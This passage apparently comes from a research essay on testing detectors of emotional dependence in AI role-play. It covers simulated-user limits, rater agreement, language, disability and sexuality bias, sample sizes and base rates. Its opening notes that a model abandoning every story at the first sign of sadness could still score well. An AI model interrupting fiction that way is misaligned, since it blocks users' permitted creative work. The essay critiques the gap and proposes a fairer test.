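*Lost in Delusion* uses sincere distress as its comparison, not fiction, so it doesn't test the distinction. A model that abandoned every story at the first sign of sadness could do very well. It would be easy to add a third version in which the same lines belong to a heroine in a story the user and model have agreed on. A good model would continue the story in that version and step in during the other two.

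Scripted conversations can't establish what dependence looks like in real people. A detector that flags a scripted dependent user has only matched the scriptwriter's idea of one. If that idea came from the same news stories the detector was trained on, both may miss the same signs. The intended labels also weren't always clear from the text. Raters with clinical training agreed well with the intended level of distress (0.81, where 1 is perfect) but less well on whether a message contained a delusion (0.57). Aquilina and colleagues also acknowledge that 16 turns is shorter than the prolonged use in published cases.

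Simulated users are often too easy to understand. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found the simulators too cooperative, too alike in style and lacking in realistic frustration and ambiguity. The AI agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. The study used practical tasks rather than love stories, but ambiguity is the main difficulty in telling Inês from her author, so the gap could be wider here. A model that interrupts an obvious scripted romance will probably interrupt real ones too, but a model that passes the simulated test still needs to be tested with people.

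### Who gets the wrong answer more often

A detector can have a low average error rate and still work badly for some writers, most obviously those who write in a different language. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, so their results don't show how EmoClassifiersV1 would classify messages from someone who plays Inês in Portuguese. Portuguese sentences can leave out the subject, which gives a detector fewer cues for telling "I can't sleep" from "she can't sleep".

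Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A company that tested its romance detector mainly on simulated users might therefore miss problems that affect these speakers.

Disability can make a person's ordinary life look like emotional dependence on a chatbot. A housebound person who sees friends on video calls would seem isolated by Zhang and colleagues' measure, which counted time with people in person. Someone who dictates messages may produce no asterisks or quotation marks, so their role-play could look sincere. The interview in the proposed test should ask what the person wants to do and whether the chatbot makes it harder, without assuming a standard social life.

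A gay man who isn't out may hide his love scenes because his parents would throw him out, so a detector that reasonably treats hiding a chatbot from family as a warning sign may misjudge him. Researchers can check for a cruder bias by changing only the characters' genders. If the estimate of dependence rises when Inês becomes Inácio, the detector is responding to the character's gender.

Each group needs enough participants for researchers to estimate its false interruption rate separately. If only 15 of the 300 sessions came from Portuguese speakers and the detector interrupted none of them, the rate for that group could still be as high as 18%. Researchers would need roughly 760 independent sessions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% rate in one and a 3% rate in another. They would also have to ask participants about disability and sexuality, which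 requires explicit consent and careful storage of the answers.

Even if a detector had the same error rates in every group, its flags would be less reliable in groups where dependence is rarer. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, half of its flags would be correct in a group where 10% of users are dependent, but only about 16% would be correct where 2% are.
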